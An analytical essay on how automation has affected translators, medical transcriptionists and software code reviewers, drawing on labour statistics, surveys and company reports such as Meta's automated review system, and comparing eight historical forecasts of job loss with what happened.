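The forecast looked accurate for several years. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that machine translation had not replaced language professionals between 2015 and 2019, though it noted concerns that post-editing would lower their wages. The 2023 figure, which Slator also reports, was slightly above a straight line to the 2026 projection. But by 2025 the occupation had gained only 5,700 jobs since 2016, less than half of the 12,100 projected. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* now projects growth of just 2 per cent over the next decade.

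Translators' median pay fell from 125 per cent of the median for all workers in 2016 to 118 per cent in 2025. The Financial Times says translators' typical wages are below the economy-wide average, perhaps because it compares them with the mean, which high earners pull up. The Bureau's pay figures leave out the self-employed, who hold 28 per cent of the jobs and have less protection when demand falls. The number of new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT launched.

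These statistics also combine translators, who work with written text, with interpreters, who work with speech or sign language. The total fell by 5.6 per cent between 2023 and 2025. If half of these workers were interpreters and their number stayed the same, the number of translators fell by 11 per cent.

### Google Translate and translator employment

Carl Frey, who co-wrote the 2013 forecast about 47 per cent of US jobs, later studied how machine translation affected translators. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) report in *Lost in translation* that translator employment declined in areas where people used Google Translate more. In the underlying study, they compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released the service as a phone app, and measured its use by regional interest in it.

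Comparing places by their use of Google Translate could mislead, because places with many immigrants may both use it more and hire more interpreters. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, an outside factor that should affect translators' jobs only by changing the use of Google Translate. They added placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. These checks supported the negative relationship between Google Translate use and translators' jobs. The researchers also found less demand for foreign language skills, including Spanish and Chinese, in other jobs.

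A slight rise in the use of Google Translate was associated with a 0.71 per cent drop in translator job growth, according to Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025). Frey estimates that between 2010 and 2023 the total effect was about 28,000 fewer jobs than the country would have had without widespread machine translation. There would then have been about 106,000 jobs in 2023 instead of 78,300, so by this estimate machine translation lowered employment by roughly a quarter. Most of the reduction came from employers not creating jobs rather than dismissing translators.

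The figure of 28,000 is less certain than the direction of the effect, because it applies differences between places to the whole country. Translators deliver their work online, and a company in Chicago may hire one in Texas, so local use of Google Translate is an imperfect measure of demand for local translators. wxrks, which sells translation software, objects that companies buy most translation through long-term contracts, while the searches come from ordinary people reading web pages. The criticism is fair, although businesses may also have adopted machine translation early in places where the public did. The data end in 2023, too early to show much of the effect of large language models.

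Frey also notes that the US translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. That is a rise of about 10 per cent, while consumer prices rose by about 18 per cent, so real spending fell. People almost certainly translated far more text, but much of the extra text went through free services and created no work for translators.

### Recent evidence on rates and workload

In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), freelancers and agencies both reported using machine translation in more than half of their translation work. Half of the agencies reported that their revenue fell in 2024, by an average of 19 per cent, while 18 per cent of agencies reported a rise. The agencies' gross margin on translation, the share of the price left after paying for the translation, stayed at 38 per cent. Clients therefore seem to have gained more from falling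 prices than these agencies, most of which are small.

Of the freelancers, 23 per cent were considering giving up freelance work. Surveys like this can err in either direction, since people who have already left the profession don't answer and worried people may be keener to take part. The number of freelancers who responded fell from 919 to 654 in a year.

Rates for a given service have changed less than these complaints suggest. Belgian agencies paid about as much per word for translation in 2024 as in 2018, though inflation had reduced the value of that pay. Girletti and Lefer also cite a 2024 European survey in which about 70 per cent of 600 respondents reported stable or rising rates. Translators can still lose income as work moves from translation to post-editing. If half of a Belgian translator's words move from translation at €0.10 to post-editing at €0.06, the average rate per word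 falls by 20 per cent even though neither rate has changed.

Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, surveyed members of the province's professional association in late 2025. Of the 197 who answered the question, 29 per cent were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. Canada's federal Translation Bureau, the main employer of Canadian translators, has announced it will cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030. Almost half of the 48 survey respondents who could supervise student placements had become less willing to do so or had stopped, which could leave fewer experienced translators to check machine output later.

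Many translators also dislike correcting machine drafts. For *Love's labour's found?* (2026), Penet, Walker and Lambert surveyed 216 British freelancers in October 2023 and found strong dissatisfaction with earnings and prospects, although most still described their work as fulfilling. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that treating the machine's text as nearly finished reduces the translator's role to "fixing" it. The Financial Times reports that many experienced translators refuse post-editing and that less skilled people are taking their place. This fits Autor and Thompson's argument that pay tends to fall when a machine takes over the hardest part of a job.

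Post-editing may be temporary too. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that language technology could push workers into narrow roles, such as checking its output for errors, that would also be at high risk of automation. The Financial Times now reports that more companies are dropping the human check because they are satisfied with the machine's translation.

### Where demand has held up

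Interpreting has held up better than written translation. ELIS Research cites reports that companies providing interpreting and audiovisual services were thriving while small translation agencies struggled. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects more work for sign language interpreters because of video relay services, which let deaf people make calls through an interpreter. Most American states require court interpreters to be certified, which makes it harder for courts to replace them with software. But growth at audiovisual companies does not necessarily help translators, as the cut in subtitle rates shows.

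Legal and medical translation were the most common specialisms in surveys of translators in Belgium and Switzerland. A mistake in a contract or a dosage can be expensive or dangerous, so clients have more reason to pay for a human check. But the surveys don't show whether demand in those fields is stable. There is even less evidence on literary translation. A 2018 Finnish study found that literary translators earned less than business and audiovisual translators, so their low pay predates the current systems.

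### Medical transcriptionists

*Medical transcriptionists* (Shniper, 2001) described an occupation with 97,260 salaried jobs in 1999. Transcriptionists typed up doctors' recordings as reports and returned them for the doctors to check and sign. Speech recognition software was already producing drafts for some of them, especially in fields with a more predictable vocabulary, such as radiology. Shniper, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reported that the Bureau expected the occupation to grow rapidly up to 2008. An ageing population would need more medical reports, and the software would not greatly reduce the need for transcriptionists because they would still have to edit the drafts.

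The forecast was right about the tasks of translators and medical transcriptionists but wrong about their jobs over the longer term. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists*, transcriptionists now most commonly work by correcting a speech recognition draft.

| Year | How doctors' notes were produced | Transcriptionist jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Mostly typed from recordings, with some machine drafts | 97,260 |
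| 2016 | Speech recognition and electronic records let doctors write some notes themselves | 57,400 |
| 2025 | Transcriptionists mostly edit drafts, and doctors document visits in real time | 42,000 |
| 2035 (projection) | – | 40,200 |

The number of medical transcriptionist jobs fell by 57 per cent between 1999 and 2025, and the true decline may be larger because the 1999 figure leaves out the self-employed. Official forecasters kept underestimating the decline. CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Medical Transcriptionists* reproduces a projection of a 3 per cent fall between 2016 and 2026, but by 2025 employment had already fallen by 27 per cent. Median pay rose from $11.67 an hour in 1999 to $19.43 in 2025, but consumer prices nearly doubled, so real pay fell by about 14 per cent.

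Speech recognition reduced transcriptionists' work. Editing a draft takes less time than typing a report, so each worker could handle more reports. Doctors also began to correct their own dictation on screen or enter notes directly into electronic records, without a transcriptionist. AI note-taking software drafts the note from the consultation, without any dictation, and the doctor checks it. More medical care increased the need for records, as Shniper expected, but a growing share of them required no transcriptionist.

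Outsourcing is another possible cause. *Medical Transcription — Is It Dead Yet?* (Clay, 2019) describes healthcare providers closing their own transcription departments and contracting the work out. Hospitals employed roughly 39,000 transcriptionists in 1999, about 40 per cent of the total, and 4,600 in 2025, or 11 per cent. Transcription companies and other support services employed about 12,600 in 2025. Even if all those jobs had come from hospitals, they would account for little more than a third of the hospital losses. Some of the remaining work may have gone to other countries, but American employment figures do not separate jobs lost that way from jobs lost to automation.

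### Why the editing stage has lasted longer in transcription

Some transcriptionists have been correcting machine drafts for at least 25 years, whereas some translation clients are dropping the human check within about a decade of neural machine translation's arrival. Most transcriptionists' jobs still disappeared during this long editing stage. It lasted partly because early speech recognition made many mistakes and doctors' time is expensive. Suppose a transcriptionist who earns $20 an hour takes six minutes to correct a report, which costs the hospital $2. A doctor who earns $120 an hour costs $2 a minute, so the hospital saves money by employing the transcriptionist if correcting the draft would take the doctor more than an extra minute. As the software improved, doctors could correct more of the reports in less time than that. The hospital could then remove the transcriptionist without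 losing its final check, because the doctor already had to read and sign the report.

A client who buys a translation often can't read one of the two languages and so can't take over the checking. That should make translators harder to remove, but the client may also miss mistakes, and a company can publish the machine's text unchecked. Translation software also improved quickly, first with neural networks and then with large language models, which shortened the period when almost every draft needed correction. Post-editing will probably last longer where mistakes can do more harm, so an online shop may stop paying for it years before a drug manufacturer does.

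## Reviewing software code written by AI

Like translators, software developers now spend much of their time correcting machine drafts. Many already reviewed code, because companies commonly have a second developer check each change to a program before it goes into use. AI has made changes much quicker to write, but reviewing has not kept up.

### How a change gets into a program

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual steps from editing code to releasing it. A developer edits a separate copy of the code and saves the edits in small bundles called commits. The developer then submits a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the main version. Other developers read the changed lines, ask for corrections and eventually merge the pull request. Every so often, they package the merged changes as a release.

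Most companies also run automated tests on each change. A test gives the program an input, such as an order for three books, and compares the result with the right answer. Tests miss problems that nobody thought to test for, but a reviewer might notice them, such as a new feature that works but shows customers each other's addresses.

Suppose a team has 350 working hours a week, and each change takes four hours to write and one to review. The team finishes 70 changes and spends 70 hours on review. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the team could finish 175 changes, but it would spend half its time on review. If the developers still spend only 70 hours on review, they will write 280 changes, and 210 of them will wait for review or be merged without it.

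Forecasts that AI will replace programmers focus on writing code. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. Others expect people to stay on as reviewers. Josh King, technology chief of the AI firm &above, told the trade publication LeadDev that review is already about half of a developer's job. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) describes two extreme visions and regards both as folk wisdom. In one, people stay firmly in charge of review, and in the other, AI agents merge changes with no human involvement.

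### Measurements of the slowdown

Many of the figures on review come from companies that sell developer tools, which have a reason to make the problem look large. One of them, the analytics company Faros, tracked 22,000 developers for about two years for its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026). Appajodu and Boyapati's *Scaling Code Reviews* describes Salesforce's own experience, and *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, by Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), gives Meta's own figures. Academic economists have also measured the effects of AI coding tools. Demirer and colleagues used data from the code-hosting site GitHub, and Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied firms that use the analytics service Jellyfish. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) summarises the Harvard results.

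| | Developers covered | Code written | Review and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faros | 22,000 | changes 51% larger, 16% more merged per developer | median time in review up 441%, 31% more changes merged unreviewed |
| Appajodu and Boyapati | Salesforce | about 30% more code | reviews slower each quarter |
| Adams and colleagues | Meta | changes 106% longer, 51% more per developer | smaller share reviewed within 24 hours |
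| Demirer and colleagues | over 100,000 on GitHub | 180% more commits | 30% more releases |
| Chen and Stratton | 718 firms | about 30% more lines | requests for corrections nearly doubled, no clear rise in finished tasks |

For each team, Faros compared the two quarters in which developers used AI least with the two in which they used it most. A 441 per cent rise in review time means a review that used to take one day now takes more than five. Faros measured elapsed time by how long a task was labelled "in review" in planning software, so a change that nobody opens for four days counts the same as one that takes four days to check. The rise therefore shows a longer queue but is little evidence of how many hours reviewers work.

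Faros' method also has weaknesses. Teams mostly used AI least at the start of the two-year period, so the comparison picks up anything else that changed over that time. Faros published only the measures that had a statistically significant relationship with AI use, which leaves out those that hardly changed. Some of its figures are also inconsistent. It found 243 per cent more production failures per merged change and 16 per cent more merged changes per developer, which would roughly quadruple the number of failures a month, but it found a rise of only 58 per cent. The measures may come from different groups of companies.

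Meta's figures are more useful because they cover one company with one system for tracking changes. If the two increases in the table apply to the same work, each developer now produces about three times as many lines as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Adams and colleagues attribute over 80 per cent of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents and say that some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. Neither Meta nor Salesforce has published how much longer reviews take.

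None of this evidence comes from a randomised trial. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to run controlled studies of AI's effect on developers' speed, but the developers keenest on AI will no longer work without it, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. Demirer and colleagues instead matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and checked that the two groups had followed the same trend before adoption.

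Researchers found that AI's effect on output shrinks at every stage between writing code and releasing it. Agents that work alongside the developer raised the number of lines of code by 741 per cent, pull requests by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent. The researchers therefore estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight at some stage and human effort stays the same, doubling the AI's output raises the result of that stage by 21 per cent, and even unlimited AI output could raise it by only 26 per cent. Review is one of the human stages, but the data don't show how much of the decline in the effect occurs there rather than in deciding what to release.

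### Too much code or bad code

Chen and Stratton found that changes stayed the same size after firms adopted coding agents, while reviewers asked for almost twice as many corrections per change. This points to poor drafts rather than volume. An updated version of their paper, which Woodruff (2026) describes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026. The data are observational, and some firms tightened their approval rules after outages, which could account for part of the increase in corrections.

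Faros and Meta both report much larger changes, so the sources disagree about volume, but they agree more about quality. Faros also blames drafts that were not ready for review, and Lines reports in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* that AI-assisted changes merge at less than half the rate of human ones. Murphy-Hill, who interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company, found that there were more and bigger changes and that authors took too little responsibility for what the AI had written.

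Forecasts of review work depend on why it has grown. If it has grown because AI writes more code, it will keep growing as AI writes more. If it has grown because the AI's drafts are poor, a better model could write more code and still leave reviewers with less to do.

Weak demand for software could also limit the growth in volume. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. Their data leave out software that companies buy or build for themselves, for which demand may be stronger.

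### Changes that nobody reviews

Faros found 31 per cent more unreviewed changes, which it defines as changes that neither a person nor an AI checked. It is unclear whether their number or their share of all merged changes rose by 31 per cent. Suppose 10 of every 100 merged changes used to be unreviewed. If the number of unreviewed changes rose by 31 per cent while all merged changes rose by 16 per cent, about 13 of 116 are now unreviewed, and reviewers check 103 instead of 90. Developers would then be doing more reviews than before and still falling further behind. If the share rose by 31 per cent, the number of unreviewed changes rose by about half.

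Public data show the same trend. CodePulse's *Analysis of 802,979 GitHub pull requests reveals self-merge rates hit 71%* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of changes longer than 1,000 lines were merged without formal review in 2025, up from 83 per cent in 2024. Public projects are a poor guide to how companies review code, since many have a single author and no one else to do it.

A formal approval doesn't guarantee that anyone read the code. Reviewsaur, a company that sells review software, examined 77,949 merged changes for *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) and measured the same projects in 2019, 2022 and 2026. Reviewers gave 62 per cent of approvals without writing a word. That share barely moved between 2019 and 2022, then rose by 8.5 percentage points. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but 509 approvals arrived faster than anybody could have read the change. At Salesforce,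 the time reviewers spent on the largest changes levelled off or fell, which Appajodu and Boyapati took as a sign that reviewers were no longer engaging with those changes.

Code changes have become more numerous and longer, so the need for review has grown, but employers have not paid for all the checking that the old standard would require. Reviewers are usually developers with their own code to write, so each hour of review takes an hour from writing. They also don't want to do much more of it. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7 per cent of their time on review. In the projects Reviewsaur measured, the busiest reviewer now handles 47 per cent more code than in 2022.

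*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that was sponsored by a company selling AI review. Of the respondents, 45 per cent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. But 47 per cent said their organisations relied on AI agents to review the code those same agents had written, which costs much less than hiring people to do it.

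### Software that reviews code

In Faros' data, the share of code changes reviewed by AI grew from zero to a quarter. An AI reviewer can leave comments for a human reviewer or approve the change itself, but only AI approval reduces the share of changes sent to people. Salesforce chose to help its reviewers with a system that groups related edits from different files and points out possible security flaws, while a person still decides whether to approve the change.

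Meta's system, RADAR, approves some changes itself:

1. It sorts changes by author. An AI tool with a poor record, such as a production failure in the past 60 days, loses the right to automatic approval.
2. A model trained on past failures scores the risk of each change. A change by a human author normally has to be among the safest 5 per cent, and one from a trusted AI tool among the safest 50 per cent.
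3. A language model reads the code. It can approve only if every edit belongs to a safe category, such as deleting unused code or correcting comments, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
4. Automated checks run, and the system merges the change.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. These changes caused production failures a fiftieth as often as others, and developers reversed them a third as often. Meta gave RADAR the safest changes, so these rates don't show that it reviews better than people. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags a tenth of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that cause failures. The flagged changes are then more than 13 times as likely to cause a failure as the rest, even before any review. To compare RADAR with human reviewers, Meta would have to assign eligible changes to one or the other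 at random.

The amount of human review this saves depends on how much code grows. With 51 per cent more changes per developer, Meta could keep hours of review level by sending people 66 per cent of changes. If reading time is proportional to a change's length, the share would have to fall to 32 per cent. It would have to fall further if software handled the changes that are quickest to review, as RADAR does. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created work for auditors, also preserves some for code reviewers, because RADAR does not approve developers' changes to code covered by the Act.

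Using AI to review code does not seem to have relieved developers so far. In Murphy-Hill's survey, developers who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume of changes than those who didn't. This is weak evidence that AI review doesn't help, because the most overloaded teams may have been the first to try it.

Better tests could replace some review, but code that passes tests may still be unacceptable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. They objected to the quality of the code and to breaches of project conventions. An AI reviewer could learn many of those conventions, so the share of changes that need a human reviewer could fall.

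Formal proof gives a stronger guarantee than tests. A developer or an AI writes a precise specification, then a proof that the program meets it for every possible input, and a simple program checks each step of the proof. Nobody then needs to read the code for violations of the specification, but somebody has to check the specification itself. For example, if the specification for a sorting program says only that the output is in ascending order, a program that deletes the whole list satisfies it. The specification must also say that the output contains the same items as the input. AI is making such proofs much easier to write, so reviewers may increasingly read specifications, which are often shorter than the code.

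### What AI agents can do without help

AI is improving fastest at work that a computer can check. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measures the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 this was about an hour. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the length doubles about every 3.6 months.

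The models did worse where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Murphy-Hill found that human reviewers are moving towards questions of design and intent, which are more like this kind of task than like finding a bug.

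OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of the rise may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varies widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run the models.

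People therefore still have to find out which results are wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. By October, the agents working for an average researcher ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day. If checking that work took a fifth as long as doing it, the researcher would spend more than nine hours a day on it, so researchers can't be checking all of it that closely.

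### Jobs for junior and senior developers

Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 in the United States fell by nearly 20 per cent between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025. Experienced developers fared better, and employment of more experienced workers across the occupations most exposed to AI held steady or grew. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, reports these findings from the records of the payroll company ADP.

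Economists disagree about how much of the fall is due to AI. The fall began when the main AI coding tools only completed lines as a developer typed, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that such tools raised releases by just 10 per cent. Rising interest rates may also have reduced hiring, and this is the explanation Iscenko and Millet favour. From 2022, US tax law made companies spread the deduction for developers' salaries over several years, which raised the short-term cost of employing them until Congress reversed the rule for domestic work in 2025.

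A hiring slowdown, whatever its cause, shrinks the youngest group first. Suppose a company has 400 developers aged 22 to 25, and each year it hires 100 new ones at 22 while 100 others turn 26. If it cuts hiring to 80 a year, the group shrinks by a fifth within four years without any dismissals, and the number of older developers hardly changes at first.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by comparing workers within the same firm. Employment still fell 13 per cent for young workers in the most exposed occupations relative to those in the least exposed. The comparison removes the effect of anything that led a firm to cut all hiring equally, including higher interest rates. It doesn't remove causes that affected developers in particular, such as the tax change, though that applied to senior developers too. AI probably caused part of the decline by 2025, but the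 early timing makes it unlikely that it caused all of it. The data also end before the coding agents of 2026, so they provide little evidence about the effect of current systems.

The growth in review favours experienced developers, because companies often let only senior staff approve changes. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior colleague could approve changes on their project, and that this colleague looked at the junior's work about once a week. Helping that junior write code faster mostly lengthens the senior's review queue. Such a company has a reason to hire fewer juniors even if it is short of reviewers. But as with junior auditors, fewer people will then later have the experience to review.

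## What separates the cases where work grew from those where it shrank

Machines took over tasks in all eight cases, but employment grew in some and shrank in others. The first table compares the forecasts with what happened, with translators and medical transcriptionists on separate rows.

| Work | Forecast | Growth | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | Cash machines replace up to 75% (1973) | Just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010 | 339,200 in 2025 |
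| Telephone operators | Large cities need 70–80% fewer (1917) | About 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 by mid-century | 40,000 in 1984 |
| Auditors | 94% probability of automation (2013) | Accountants and auditors up 44%, 1983–2000 | Effect of AI small and unclear up to 2019 |
| Radiologists | AI does better within five years, so stop training them (2016) | Up about 10% in ten years | Shortage in 2026 |
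| Second readers of mammograms | One reader with software could replace two (2008) | None recorded | 92% fewer second readings in a Swedish trial, no reported job cuts |
| Content moderators | AI copes with some linguistic nuance in five to ten years (2018) | 4,500 to about 15,000 at Facebook, 2017–18 | Job cuts at TikTok and Meta's contractors from 2024 |
| Interpreters and translators | 18% more jobs, 2016–26 | 68,200 in 2016 to 78,300 in 2023 | 73,900 in 2025 |
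| Medical transcriptionists | Rapid growth up to 2008 (2001) | None recorded | 97,260 in 1999 to 42,000 in 2025 |
| Code reviewers | People stay in charge, or AI merges code alone | More code to review, no count of jobs | AI reviews a growing share of changes |

The next table lists features that might explain the differences. Its last column rates the evidence that technology caused the change in the amount of work.

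| Work | Share of the task automated | Human tasks left | Legal protection | Evidence that technology was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | Much cash handling, later many whole visits | Selling services, unusual requests | None | Weak for the growth, moderate for the decline |
| Telephone operators | Nearly all of an ordinary local call | Long-distance calls, enquiries, emergencies | None | Strong for local job losses |
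| Auditors | Matching records, flagging odd entries | Judging estimates, questioning managers, signing | Law requires audits | Weak in either direction |
| Radiologists | Very little by 2025 | Reading whole scans, advising doctors, signing | Payment rules, insurance | Weak |
| Second readers | About 92% of second readings in the trial | First readings, highest-risk scans | German guideline requires two readers | Strong for readings, none for jobs |
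| Content moderators | Half of Meta's review requests | Appeals, hard cases | EU bars fully automated decisions on complaints | Weak for the growth, moderate for the cuts |
| Translators | The first draft | Correcting the draft | Little, except for court interpreters | Moderate |
| Medical transcriptionists | Most of the typing | Correcting drafts | None | Moderate |
| Code reviewers | A minority of reviews | Design, intent, risky changes | Some code under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Weak |

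### Elastic demand and ordinary growth

Elastic demand explains why weaving jobs grew in the nineteenth century, but lower prices caused little of the growth in these cases. Laws, population and income can account for the extra bank branches, doctors ordered more scans mostly for reasons other than faster reading, and Facebook hired moderators under political pressure.

Ordinary growth in demand can also protect jobs. A larger population buys more goods and services, which usually takes more workers even when productivity is rising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that the automation literature usually leaves this growth out, in an article on occupations that other writers consider vulnerable to AI.

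Whether growth in demand makes up for automation depends on how fast the automation happens. Suppose demand for a service grows by 5 per cent a year for reasons unrelated to technology. If machines remove 3 per cent of the labour in each unit every year, total hours still rise by almost 2 per cent a year. If they remove 10 per cent a year, hours fall by about 5.5 per cent a year. If they remove half the labour at once, hours take 14 years to recover. American radiologists have been in the first situation, with fast growth in scans and little automation. Moderators at Meta are closer to the last.

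### Tasks that stay with people

The tasks left to people distinguish the cases where work grew from those where it shrank better than demand does. Telephone operators lost ordinary local calls but kept the complicated ones, and their numbers rose until the middle of the twentieth century. Auditors and radiologists have kept most of their work so far.

Medical transcriptionists are the exception. Somebody still had to correct the machine's draft, but doctors increasingly did it themselves. A task that automation leaves to people protects an occupation only if no one else can do it more cheaply and customers still want it done. Some translation clients, for example, have dropped the human check.

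This explanation is also much easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. In 1964 an economist thought the remaining operators' work was too varied for any machine in the foreseeable future, but their numbers then fell by more than four-fifths in 20 years. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) identified three "bottlenecks" that would protect workers: handling objects in awkward spaces, creative intelligence and social intelligence.

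Thirteen years later, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) argues that AI has narrowed all three. It cites a 2025 study in which several language models averaged 82 per cent on tests of emotional intelligence, while people averaged 56 per cent. Forecasters in 2013 would have been unwise to treat social skill as permanently human, although a high test score does not show that a model can comfort a patient.

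### Legal requirements and slow reorganisation

Legal protection separates the cases almost perfectly. Auditors and radiologists, whose work legal, payment or insurance rules protect, have not declined, while tellers, operators and transcriptionists had no such protection and eventually did. The comparison can't show how much the rules contributed, because the protected occupations were also exposed to capable AI most recently and have had the least of their work automated.

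A rule that requires a person to do a task protects only the person it names. Doctors have to sign medical reports, which kept them in the process but didn't protect the transcriptionists who typed the reports. Rules also change once a machine works well enough. Frey and Osborne noted in 2013 that California and Nevada were already changing their laws to allow driverless cars.

How long organisations take to rebuild around a machine explains when work disappears better than whether it does. AT&T installed its first dial telephones 30 years after the invention of the automatic switch, and the Bell System took another 59 years to close its last manual exchange. Bank teller numbers peaked about 40 years after the first American cash machine. But the number of interpreters and translators was falling within nine years of neural machine translation coming into wide use.

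AT&T had to change its telephones, directories and billing before it could do without operators. A company that already receives posts or documents as digital files can send them to a new model and change little else, so delays of half a century are a poor guide to how long it will take to automate the work.

### Oks's claim about new ways of working

Oks (2026) instead argues in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that automating tasks within an existing way of working rarely removes a job, and that jobs disappear when a new way of working makes them unnecessary.

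Tellers fit this claim fairly well. Their numbers held up alongside cash machines and fell as customers moved to banking apps, although card payments, low interest rates and the pandemic also contributed. Transcriptionists fit it partly. Speech recognition made them faster within the old system, while electronic records let doctors do without them.

Telephone operators are harder to fit to Oks's claim. The dial system connected calls, as operators had, and customers used the service for the same purpose as before. Yet when a city introduced the system, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Oks could reply that this was a new way of working, because callers now dialled for themselves and AT&T had to reorganise much of its business. But if every machine that removes a job counts as a new way of working, no evidence could contradict the claim.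 A fair test would classify each technology before anyone knew its effect on jobs.

Content moderation is a clearer counterexample. Meta's language models review the same kinds of posts that human reviewers did, and were trained partly on their past decisions. The way of working hardly changed, but the models took over half of the review requests. The job cuts have other possible causes, including looser rules and moves to cheaper countries, so the case contradicts Oks more clearly on the amount of work than on jobs. The Swedish breast screening trial is similar evidence, since software removed most second readings from an otherwise familiar process.

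A simpler distinction, which covers more of the cases, is whether each item of work still reaches a person. Radiologists still read every scan that software checks for lung nodules. But an ordinary call on a dial telephone never reached an operator, a post checked by Meta's models may never reach a reviewer, and a customer who deposits a cheque by phone never reaches a teller. Cash machines fit this distinction less well. They handled entire withdrawals without a teller, but tellers kept many other transactions while banks opened more branches.

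Bessen's emphasis is almost the opposite of Oks's. He sees no particular reason to expect large overall job losses from changes other than automation, such as obsolete products, reorganised firms and self-service, because they create some jobs as they eliminate others. He thinks automation might cause net losses because it reduces the labour in each unit of output. The two positions are compatible if Oks is describing a single occupation and Bessen is describing employment as a whole. For example, closing a bank branch can end a teller's job even if the economy gains a job elsewhere.

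### Survival, growth and famous examples

Bessen found that automation eliminated only one of about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, the elevator operator. He attributes the loss of other occupations to other causes. Boardinghouse keepers disappeared because demand for the service changed, and telegraph operators because their technology became obsolete. Oks would presumably attribute the loss of telegraph operators to a new way of working. Bessen's count therefore leaves out the kind of loss that Oks considers most important.

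An occupation also survives in such a count as long as some people still work in it. Telephone operators survived until 1984 by this measure, although their number had fallen 88 per cent from its mid-century level. Saying that an occupation grew is a much stronger claim, because it means more people work in it than before.

Famous cases are an even less reliable guide to what usually happens. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) admits to a wrong guess that teller numbers had fallen. The example spread because so many people would have guessed the same. Telephone operators became a standard example because almost all of their work disappeared. An occupation that loses a tenth of its workers over 20 years attracts little attention, however common such declines are. People remember several of the eight cases here because somebody made a bold forecast, so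 the proportion that grew is no basis for estimating the odds for the next occupation.

Before the current AI systems arrived, the Bureau of Labor Statistics examined occupations that widely cited works had named as vulnerable to robots and AI. It compared their growth in 1999–2009 and 2008–18 with its projections for 2019–29, and found little support for a general acceleration in job losses.

Broad job titles can make an example look larger than it is. The Bureau notes that some estimates of jobs at risk from self-driving trucks used a category of three million drivers, only 1.7 million of whom drove heavy trucks. Some of those drove vehicles such as cement mixers, which don't cover the long motorway routes that suit self-driving best.

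Looking at all occupations together avoids the problem of choosing examples. In one of his estimates, Bessen found that average computer use was associated with 1.7 per cent faster job growth a year in an occupation. Subtracting the losses in other occupations in the same industry reduced the gain to 0.45 per cent. In another estimate, the net effect was close to zero. Low-wage occupations tended to lose jobs and high-wage ones to gain them. Bessen does not claim that computers caused the growth, but his figures make it unlikely that computers had caused large net job losses by then.

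### The estimate that 47 per cent of jobs were at high risk

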